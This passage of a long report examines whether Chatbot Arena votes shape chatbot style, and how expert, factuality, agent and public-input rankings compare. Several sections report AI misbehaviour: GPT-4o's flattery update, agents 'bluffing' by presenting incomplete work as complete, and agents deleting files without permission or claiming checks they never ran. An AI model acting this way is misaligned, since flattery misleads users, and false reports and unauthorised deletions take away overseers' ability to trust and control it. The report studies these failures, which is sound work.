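That timing counts against votes as the original source of the habits, but it doesn't rule out an indirect effect. OpenAI, for instance, takes its example answers from people and from existing models. If an existing model had learned its style from Arena votes, a new one could copy that style even if its developer used no votes.

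### Paid raters and AI judges

Developers also pay people to compare answers, and these raters may have similar tastes to Arena's voters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this for one part of style, agreement with the user. They compared votes from Arena with two other datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers working for the AI company Anthropic chose the more helpful answer. Community Alignment sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. An AI model graded how much each answer agreed with the user's claims.

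| Result | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less | +8.6 points | +10.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap when the user made a false moral or personal claim | +23.4 points | +3.4 points | −2.3 points |

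When one answer agreed more than the other, Arena's voters chose it 59% of the time (28.4 out of 48.2), and so did the crowdworkers. A developer could therefore have trained a model to be somewhat agreeable without Arena data.

Arena's voters do stand out in the last row, which covers claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged to be wrong. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of voters matters. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each of these figures is based on more than 100 comparisons, and with about 100 the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The two answers in an Arena pair also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won for other reasons. People in the Community Alignment study may also have judged more carefully because the task drew attention to values.

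AI judges are another possible cause. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers during training, and Borisov and colleagues cite several studies in which AI judges preferred longer answers of similar quality. In one, judges preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

The instructions given to an AI judge can also encourage flattery in the model being trained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, it wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than a version trained with judges told to play those qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect. When they chose qualities at random, wrongful agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

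### Product tests and written rules

OpenAI also adjusts style using data from ChatGPT. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in January 2026 it shortened the time one of its models spends thinking before it answers, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. On SEAL Showdown, however, people tended to prefer answers that took longer. The two settings aren't directly comparable, but a developer could draw different conclusions from its own users' data than from side-by-side votes.

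Some style choices come from written policy. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, including that they should not flatter users. In September 2025, OpenAI expanded its guidance on the models' default personality. Staff who write such rules can favour a style that voters dislike, or have their own reasons for keeping one that voters like.

### The GPT-4o flattery episode

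In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the sycophancy worse.

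The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before launch. A small group of ChatGPT users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen problems with the model's behavior, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

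OpenAI's detailed account does not mention Arena. The feedback came from ordinary users of a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. So a developer can end up with a flattering model without the influence of leaderboard voters. But this is OpenAI's own version of events, which it called an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. People who click a thumbs-up button are also a self-selected group, though they do use the product.

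People may also like an answer when they first read it and think less of it later. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants who got a more sycophantic version found it less useful and less enjoyable than those who got the standard one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. The standard version was already fairly sycophantic, so people may like some validation without wanting more. Goedecke similarly contrasts judging answers with using them, a distinction that applies to ChatGPT's feedback buttons as much as to Arena's votes.

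### Plainer models and changing defaults

In January 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had become "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis, as a user quotes in the forum thread *How i can turn off emojis?*. But the March version that reached second place on Arena used fewer emojis, less formatting and more concise answers, according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). It rose from fifth place and gained 30 points over the January version, as BlockTempo reported. With that lead, it should win about 54% of votes against the January version, though its better coding may account for the gain.

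ChatGPT continued in this direction in 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default model on 5 May, cut back on "gratuitous emojis", according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant update to make ChatGPT smarter with fewer emoji*. On 28 May OpenAI promised fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". It had attributed its March changes in tone to user feedback. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own updates, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that voters keep pushing ChatGPT towards more decoration. Arena might still have contributed to the shift, because its main ranking now adjusts for length and formatting, which gives developers less reason to add either.

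Models can also reach the top without relying on layout. In a leaderboard table that Willison reproduced in April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first both before and after style control. ChatGPT-4o-latest and GPT-4.5 ranked second both times, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from second to fourth. The three models that kept their ranks may still have used plenty of formatting.

Anthropic's recent results are limited evidence that plain models can do well with voters. Goedecke describes the company's earlier models as relatively plain, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second in October 2026, but that ranking had already removed the estimated effect of style. Raw votes can still penalise a plain model heavily, as GPT-5.3's low raw rank on compar:IA suggests.

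Meta's case is the clearest known example of a model tuned for leaderboard voters, but it is weaker evidence for the critique than Surge AI suggests. If Zuckerberg was right, the version of Maverick that Meta released to the public had none of that tuning.

People who dislike a chatbot's style can sometimes change it. ChatGPT's settings, for example, include a choice of tone and controls for warmth and emojis. But people who leave these settings alone get the default style, and it is unclear how many change them.

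### How could so few people matter?

Arena claimed 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, and OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September. That is one Arena visitor for every 120 ChatGPT users, but the periods differ, and ChatGPT's monthly total must be at least as large as its weekly one. Most Arena visitors may also never vote. If one in eleven votes, as in 2024, Arena has about 900,000 voters a month, or one for every 1,300 weekly ChatGPT users. Many of these voters presumably use ChatGPT too.

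These ratios are a poor measure of voters' influence. A developer can use a few thousand votes to choose between two versions of a model, and the choice then affects everyone who uses the chosen version. That influence depends on how much weight the developer gives the votes and how far they differ from its other evidence.

Suppose a developer combines Arena votes with all its other reward signals. Let *a* be the reward that the votes give for some extra formatting, *b* the reward from everything else, and *w* the weight on the votes. The total reward is

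$$w a + (1 - w) b$$

If *a* is 0.25 and *b* is −0.05, the developer's other evidence slightly favours plain answers, but the model will learn to add formatting if the votes' weight, *w*, is more than one sixth. If *b* is also positive, because paid raters and AI judges also rate formatted answers higher, the model will learn to add formatting even when *w* is zero, and the votes will affect only how strong that tendency becomes.

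Outsiders don't know these numbers for any leading chatbot. OpenAI says its reward signals come from "a variety of sources" but doesn't say whether these include public leaderboards. Voters could also influence a model without any reward signal, if its developer uses Arena scores to choose which version to release or trains it on answers from highly ranked models.

Arena's votes shaped at least one experimental model. They have probably also reinforced a style in some other models that paid raters and AI judges reward too. But there isn't good evidence that Arena's voters set the style of the most widely used chatbots, or that those chatbots would write very differently if Arena had never existed.

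### Training with and without Arena's votes

Researchers could test part of the claim directly by showing the same pairs of answers to Arena voters, paid raters and a representative sample of the public. They would train a separate reward model on an equal number of judgments from each group, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot, starting from a version that had finished supervised fine-tuning. Another copy would get no preference training. Every group should judge the same pairs because differences in topic or answer quality could otherwise look like differences in taste.

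The researchers would compare the length and formatting of the copies' answers, their use of emojis, and their willingness to agree with false claims. If the copy trained on Arena votes wrote much like the one trained on the public's votes, there would be much less reason to worry about a narrow group setting the style. If the two differed, ordinary people should use both for their own tasks over several weeks, without knowing which was which, because first impressions misled OpenAI in April 2025. Singh and colleagues have trained models with different amounts of Arena data, but they measured win rates and exam results rather than style.

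This experiment would establish whether Arena's voters could give a chatbot a distinctive style. To find out whether they have, a developer would have to retrain a released model without Arena's votes, prompts or test results, which would be expensive. Large developers could run a cheaper check with records they probably already have. They could rank their past candidate models once by Arena score and once by tests on their own users, then see how often the winners differed and whether the Arena winners consistently gave longer or more heavily formatted answers.

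## Do expert and occupational leaderboards correct the bias?

Arena and other evaluators have tried four ways to make rankings depend less on the taste of casual voters. They select hard prompts, sort prompts by occupation, let only qualified people judge, or replace votes with checks of facts and behaviour.

| Remedy | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hard or expert prompts | Which questions count | Volunteers judge the answers |
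| Occupational rankings | Which subjects count | Volunteers judge the answers |
| Qualified voters | Who judges | Judges still pick the answer they prefer |
| Checks of facts or behaviour | What earns points | On Arena, volunteers still supply the requests |

### Expert prompts

Chatbot Arena added a category for hard prompts in May 2024. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists seven criteria, including whether a prompt needs knowledge of a particular field, has several parts or calls for technical accuracy. LMSYS used Meta's Llama 3 70B to check more than a million prompts against these criteria, but not to grade answers. Users' votes still determined the models' rankings.

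In November 2025 LMArena launched Arena Expert, which the company's *Studying the Frontier* describes as including only the hardest prompts from expert users. Its help page (Arena, 2026) refers to prompts from "expert contributors", which readers select from the same menu as any other category. Neither page mentions checking qualifications. The public voting records don't include occupations, so the label presumably depends on the prompt itself, and a student who pastes in a difficult exam question might count as an expert.

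The filter affects whose votes count, because the person who writes a prompt on Arena also judges the answers. If specialists write most of the difficult prompts, they also cast most of the votes in the expert ranking, though they are still people who chose to visit the site.

The order of models changes considerably. On 1 December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465 in the general ranking and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460, so Grok should have won 50.7% of votes between them. On expert prompts Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440, which gives Claude a predicted win rate of 64.7%. LMArena compared 139 models in this way, with style control applied to both rankings:

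| Model or group | Expert score minus general score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking version | +52 |
| Median of 42 thinking models | +15 |
| Median of 97 other models | −9 |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 |
| GPT-4o versions | −29 to −39 |
| Google's open-weight Gemma models | −33 to −70 |

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so two rankings must be put on a common scale before their scores can be compared. LMArena labels its expert scores "adjusted" but doesn't explain the adjustment in this post. Adding the same amount to every expert score would change a single figure such as +85, but not the 110-point swing between Claude and Grok. The post also gives no margins of error for these differences, which would matter for smaller gaps such as the one between the two versions of Opus 4.5.

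LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Harder questions could produce the same pattern with ordinary voters, because more models would fail in ways that anyone could see. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing the same expert prompts and answers to both specialists and ordinary voters. The ranking is useful to someone who mostly asks difficult questions either way, but it would be evidence that different judges prefer different models only if the experts' standards explain the gaps.

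### Sorting by occupation

Arena's occupational rankings use prompts associated with a profession, regardless of who wrote them. A question about a lease could come from a lawyer or a tenant, and the two may want different answers. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that profession as well as topic influenced which models people preferred on Scale's SEAL Showdown. They could separate profession from topic because Scale Labs took job titles from users' résumés.

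Choosing the right subject also doesn't make voters notice mistakes. Jung and colleagues tested this on the mathematics prompts in Arena's 2025 release. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked out 2,773 questions with a definite answer, and then GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each graded the responses. The researchers kept the 2,143 battles where both graders agreed about each response.

In 23% of these battles, or about 490, one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer, and the AI graders could also have made errors. Still, a mathematics ranking built from these votes would sometimes reward a model for a wrong answer. The mistakes Jung and colleagues found often involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes and discounts.

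Both answers were correct in another 67% of battles, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those, so they were evidently judging something besides correctness. The winning answers were about as likely to be concise (50%) as elaborate (48%).

### Rankings fitted to one user

A reader could also ask for a ranking of models on their own kind of request. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, the prediction system that Arena's researchers trained on votes, can produce one. Contrary Research explains that LMArena introduced it partly because some models ranked too low when the prompts didn't match their strengths. In effect, each model's score ξ depends on the prompt, x:

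$$P(A \text{ beats } B \text{ on } x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A(x) - \xi_B(x))}}$$

A company could run a thousand of its customers' questions through such a system and average the predictions. This would correct for Arena's unusual mix of topics, but the predictions would still reflect the taste of Arena's past voters. Two people who type the same prompt would get the same ranking, even if one wants a much shorter answer than the other.

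The tool that Jung and colleagues built gives users more control. They can choose topics, set weights, and read sample prompts to check that a topic is relevant. One of the ten practitioners who tried it had considered Claude Opus the best model, but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they selected. Another, choosing a model for teaching mathematics, kept the school and early university topics and dropped the advanced ones.

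The sessions lasted 45 minutes and didn't test whether the chosen model worked better on the job. Jung and colleagues also warn that people may build a ranking around narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A manager could adjust the weights until a preferred supplier came first, although co-workers could at least see the weights and argue about them.

### Paying for qualified judges

Some leaderboards use different judges. For Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), researchers asked physicians to compare 11 language models in real-world settings. A physician may notice a dangerous dose that would look plausible to a patient. LMArena announced a partnership in August 2025 to expand BiomedArena, which evaluates models for biomedical research.

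Recruiting judges is expensive. For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $132,400 recruiting and training people to judge how well 15 models handled social situations, such as a tense reunion between two former colleagues. They collected 17,676 votes, at about $7.50 each. The judging took much more work than clicking a button on Arena, because judges gave separate verdicts on nine aspects of each answer and had to explain their choices in writing.

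At least three people judged each comparison, and the majority verdict counted. With 5,702 scenarios spread over 105 pairs of models, each model was in about 760 comparisons. By the rough formula for Arena's scores, the margin of error is about 25 points either way. Wang and colleagues also discarded cases where all three judges disagreed, which removes careless votes but also some sincere differences of opinion.

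Recruitment doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max came second, and another Qwen model generated the scenarios.

OpenAI's GDPval uses judges with professional knowledge. Epoch AI describes it as covering 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The tasks call for finished work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and records a win, a loss or a tie for the model.

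GDPval can show whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, while Arena only compares models with each other. But GDPval's headline score depends on how ties are counted. A model that wins 35% of comparisons and ties 20% could be reported as beating the professional 35% of the time, or as matching or beating the professional 55% of the time. GDPval's public leaderboard reports both kinds of figure.

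GDPval covers only the highest-earning, mostly computer-based occupations in each sector, so it replaces the interests of Arena's visitors with those of well-paid American office workers. Experts may still prefer the better-looking of two equally sound presentations, sometimes for good professional reasons.

Other tests replace the choice between two answers with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer must contain or avoid. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) covers four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care physician. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance, has 1,346 tasks in 80 categories. A friendly tone or a neat table raises the score only if the rubric gives points for it, but whoever writes the rubric has to decide beforehand what matters.

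APEX uses AI judges to apply its rubrics, which is cheaper than paying experts to read every answer, but these judges can have their own preferences. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. A detailed rubric should leave less room for this self-preference than an open choice.

### Checking the facts

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact checks. Arena takes a random sample of battles, extracts the individual claims in each answer, and keeps only those that can be checked on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

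Arena fits one set of scores to both kinds of result. Leaving out a small technical term, the total penalty is

$$L = (1 - w) L_{\text{votes}} + w L_{\text{facts}}$$

where w is the weight on factuality, 25% by default. Setting w to zero gives the ordinary ranking, and setting it to 100% ignores the votes.

Arena says that with the default weight, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". This is true of very inaccurate models, but less clearly true of moderately inaccurate ones. When the gaps between models are small, the combined score is roughly three quarters of the vote score plus one quarter of the factuality score. A model with an 18-point lead in votes would therefore stay ahead until it was 54 points behind on factuality, where its rival would get about 58% of the points in the fact checks between them.

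The audit covered about 130,000 text battles and 1.3 million claims. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of claims were true, which leaves about two false claims for every three answers. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and human preference, so popularity is not a reliable sign of accuracy, even if popular models are usually capable.

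Most of the models ranked highest by votes lost points as the weight given to facts rose. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level. Yet when LMArena switched from general to expert prompts a few months earlier, Anthropic's models had the largest average gain of any company's. The two corrections favour different developers, so neither simply removes the voters' bias and leaves the true ranking.

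The measure also favours cautious answers. An answer with one claim that is 99% likely to be true narrowly beats an answer with ten useful claims that average 95%. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the other gets a tie when those claims are true and a win when they are false. Arena relies on the human votes to penalise evasive answers. The method also averages over claims, so it gives an error in a date the same weight as an error in a dose.

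One of the main doubts about style control is that it can penalise useful detail. Arena's fact checks address this by penalising a long answer only if it contains errors. But Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says that readers have to turn the measure on. A developer can therefore announce its place in the main table without mentioning the fact checks.

### Ranking agents without pairwise votes

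Agent Mode gives one model a job to carry out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The user sees one result, so there are no two answers to compare. When it launched the ranking in June 2026, Arena instead combined five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task was "approve" | User |
| Praise and complaint | Praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | User |
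| Steerability | The user accepts the model's fix after correcting it | User |
| Recovery from errors | Few further attempts after a failed command | Tool log |
| Tool hallucination | The model never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Tool log |

Arena assigns models to sessions at random and estimates how much each one changes the outcome. For model m and a signal Y, the effect is

$$\tau_m = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E[Y \mid k]$$

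where K is the number of models. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 62%, its effect is +8 percentage points. Arena then averages the effects across signals. Random assignment matters because otherwise people might save their hardest jobs for the model they trusted most.

Missing feedback remains a problem. When an agent fails badly, some users may leave without clicking anything. If this happens more often with one model than another, the remaining approvals will make the first model look better than it is.

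People using agents have a better basis for judgment than someone comparing two chat answers, because they have often asked for something they intend to use. But Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may click "approve" or thank the agent. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 showed how approval from ordinary users can encourage flattery, and counting praise carries a similar risk. The two signals from tool logs don't carry that risk, but a model can use its tools without error and still do the wrong job.

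Programming is also prominent here. In one week, 17.5% of about 160,000 tasks involved writing code and 8.9% debugging, compared with about 30% for programming and related subjects in the 2025 text prompts. Arena has since split the ranking into categories such as work, coding and chat.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, draws on more than a million sessions with 69 models, counting different settings of the same model separately. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But on task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,346 and Fable had 1,338. Fable's overall lead must come largely from the other signals, which are praise against complaint, steerability and reliable use of the command line. The index also lists the median cost of a task, which an ordinary vote leaves out. A task cost $33.11 with Fable and $2.17 with Gemini 4 Carbon,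 which scored 1,291.

### The alignment index

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a ranking that compares 27 models across about 90,000 agent sessions. Failures in those sessions included deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that were never run. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and Arena reported improvement from one generation to the next.

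Real sessions can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they contain few examples of any rare failure. If the sessions were divided evenly among the models, each would have had about 3,300. Suppose one model deletes files without permission once in 1,000 sessions and another does so twice. The expected counts would be about three and seven, and chance could easily produce a gap that size between two equally reliable models, or reverse it.

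*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) put 24 models through 904 scenarios designed to test 37 behaviours. AI scored the responses, and the researchers checked the scoring against human judges. A designed test can put every model in the same dangerous situation, though a model might behave differently in real work. The results suggest that models that behave well in one respect tend to do so in others, which gives some support to summarising alignment in a single score.

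Both measures can catch conduct that a voter would miss. A person comparing two polished reports can't tell from the text that one agent skipped the checks it describes.

### What experts can settle

Experts who sign up to compare chatbots also select themselves, and they are probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. There are fewer of them than general voters, so their rankings have wider margins of error unless someone pays for many judgments.

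Qualified judges may also share the crowd's taste. Most contributors to SEAL Showdown had a college education, and they too tended to prefer longer answers. Qualified judges don't always agree with one another, either. In the founders' 2024 check, the Berkeley students agreed only slightly more often than chance.

Expertise is most useful for judging whether an answer is correct. A physician can judge better than a patient whether a treatment is safe, but the patient knows better whether the explanation was clear or the tone was cold. A model's technical ability is also a poor guide to its manner. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar results on science and coding tests could differ widely in how well they handled social situations.

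Some disagreements have no expert answer. Jung and colleagues looked at 81 battles over political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side, the other presented several views, and voters picked a winner. The one-sided answer won 54% of the time, too close to half to show a preference either way. A historian could correct the facts in both answers but would have no special authority over whether a chatbot used by millions should take a side.

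The developer of a health chatbot could have physicians reject unsafe or incorrect answers, then have a representative group of patients choose among the rest. The physicians' taste for technical detail would have less influence on the chatbot's style, and patients couldn't choose a dangerous answer because they liked its manner.

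## Does open voting count as public input on AI behaviour?

Arena's founders describe voting as a way to influence AI as well as to rank models. LMArena wanted to create a place where people could try the best models and "shape their future through collective feedback". In 2025 LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. If so, a developer might claim that the public helped decide how its chatbot behaves.

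### The case for yes

Anyone with an internet connection can vote for free, without qualifications. The votes are blind, so a famous brand gets no advantage, and the ranking is public. Developers also take notice. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) reports more than 300 pre-release model tests.

Voters on Arena also write the questions, so a nurse can ask about night shifts and a Welsh speaker can ask in Welsh. In most public consultations the organiser decides what to ask, and a company running one could leave out a subject that embarrasses it.

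Voting on real answers also forces people to make trade-offs that general principles leave open. Nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot should be both kind and honest, but a voter shown a kind answer and a blunt one has to choose.

The founders' case against relying on experts is partly practical. Co-founder Ion Stoica said almost all the experts they approached were too busy to judge answers, ZDNet Korea reports. Angelopoulos also objected on principle, arguing that the world is moving away from making experts the final judges of everything and that people can have worthwhile opinions without a doctorate. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) discuss putting models in front of millions of users and letting them vote. The firm is an investor in Arena, but the argument against relying on experts is still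 a good one for matters of taste, where experts have no special authority.

### Six standards for public input

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes two schools of thought in political theory about what makes a collective decision legitimate. Social choice theory studies formulas for combining many people's preferences into one result. Many methods of training chatbots on human preferences draw on it, including those that use Bradley-Terry. Deliberative theory emphasises discussion, in which people weigh arguments before deciding, as in a citizens' assembly.

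Huang and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the principles for an AI should come from a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People who dislike some of the principles may still accept them if they think the process was fair.

These ideas suggest six standards for public input:

- inclusion: the people affected can take part, and those who do resemble the rest
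- equal weight: no participant counts for more than another
- understanding: participants know what they are deciding
- reasons: participants explain their views and hear other people's
- response: developers have to answer the result, even if they reject it
- contest: participants can challenge the result or the rules behind it

The first three resemble criteria that the political scientist Robert Dahl set out for democracy. Arena meets part of the first and falls well short of most of the others.

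Arena is open to everyone, but it doesn't find out who isn't voting. An election authority can use its register of voters to report which districts had low turnout. Arena has no such register. About a quarter of its users seem to work in software development.

Its votes don't give people equal weight either, because frequent visitors can cast far more of them than anyone else.

Even if everyone had one vote, the choice of formula could decide the winner. Khalaf and colleagues point out that a model can beat every other model head to head and still not rank first under Bradley-Terry. Suppose A wins 51% of its battles with B and 51% of its battles with C, while B wins 90% of its battles with C. If every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by their average win rates:

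| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 90% | 69.5% |
| C | 49% | 10% | – | 29.5% |

B ranks first, although most people who compared A with B preferred A. There are reasonable arguments for either winner, but Arena's staff chose the formula without input from voters.

Voters know they are comparing two answers, and LMArena tells them in general terms that developers learn from the votes. But they don't know how any particular vote will be used. Someone who picks the longer of two explanations of the French Revolution may be helping a developer choose a wordier model for everyone.

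Voters also don't give reasons. A developer can see that people rejected an answer but has to guess whether they disliked its length, its tone or a mistake in it. Style control can't settle this, because it doesn't separate length from usefulness. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, makes a related point about training chatbots on the "opaque choices" of paid raters. If a developer instead trains a model on written principles, the public can read and argue about them.

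Developers respond to Arena's votes, but nothing obliges them to. LMArena acknowledged that developers make "different choices about how to use and value human preferences". By contrast, OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results of a public consultation in June 2023, though it remained free to reject them. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the population, submitted and ranked their priorities for AI safety, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*.

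Voters have few ways to contest Arena's decisions. They can complain or stop voting, and LMArena says it shows new and leading models more often because users ask it to. But its staff decide which complaints to act on, and they have paying customers to consider as well as voters. Researchers have had more success. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly after Singh and colleagues criticised the platform in 2025, but their study relied on data and technical skill that an ordinary voter doesn't have.

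### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

Someone voting on Arena judges which answer is better for their own request. Public input on AI behaviour requires judging how a chatbot should treat everyone who makes such a request and everyone its answers affect. The two judgments can conflict when an answer pleases the user but harms someone else.

Suppose a man in a block of flats is tired of his smoke alarm going off when he cooks. Answer A tells him he is right to be annoyed and explains how to disconnect the alarm. Answer B suggests moving it further from the cooker or fitting a less sensitive type. He votes for A because it agrees with him and disconnecting the alarm takes only a minute.

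Imagine scoring the consequences, with his own share of the fire risk already counted:

| | Value to the user | Value to the neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The vote reflects only the first column. The neighbours have most to lose, but they never see the answers.

Recruiting a more representative group of voters would not solve this. If everyone in the building had the same problem and voted on their own alarm, A would win unanimously. If they all followed its advice, each would gain 2 points from a quieter kitchen but lose 5 from the neighbours' disconnected alarms, leaving them all worse off than if they had followed B. Yet the same people might well say no if asked whether chatbots should help residents disconnect smoke alarms.

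The example is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how often voters reward answers that harm other people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena's voters favoured agreement with false moral or personal claims, which tentatively suggests that it may happen. But many requests affect only the user. If someone wants a poem or help with a spreadsheet, their preference is most of what a developer needs to know.

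### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans how a chatbot should behave and trained one on their answers. A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial that included them had produced poor data. This could have excluded many people, since 42% of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

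The researchers told participants that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing any that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. The reason was practical, but it still meant that the researchers decided which public demands could go forward.

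To choose the final statements, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement *s*, the researchers multiplied the estimated probability of agreement in each group *g*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. No probability can be more than 1, so a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in both groups. Suppose the larger group contains 65% of participants, and 95% of that group agree with a statement but only 45% of the smaller group do. Overall, 77.5% of participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.43 and falls below the cutoff.

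*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes this project as pointing towards a more democratic kind of AI training but warns that it involves "a kind of rule by the majority". That warning is only partly right. The larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one, but a minority spread across both groups had no such protection. A statement that 10% of each group objected to would still score 0.81 and pass.

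Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their written principles, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's own. About half the ideas appeared in both sets. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at mathematics and language tasks. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

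This is much clearer evidence of public influence than a change in a chatbot's Arena rank, because the researchers changed only the principles. But participants did not decide what the model should do when two principles conflict. They could vote on statements or add new ones, but could not discuss them directly. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the principles.

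### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests for which reasonable people might want different answers. For each request, they ranked four answers by their own preference, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for judging the answers.

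OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. Participants agreed with the AI's choices about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the AI ranker had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. The 80% figure may therefore overstate how well the written rules matched participants' views.

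Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company published its data and the changes it had considered. This process comes closer to a duty to respond than anything on Arena. However, OpenAI chose the requests, reviewed the proposals itself and never asked participants whether the final wording reflected their views.

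Participants gave reasons, which Arena's voters don't, but the survey had the same weakness as the smoke alarm vote. OpenAI acknowledges that the survey measured individual preferences on specific requests and may not have accounted for wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion. Its staff considered those effects during their review. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of work as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. But a survey of this size whose results the company can reject gives the public some influence, not control.

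### A voting platform run by the state

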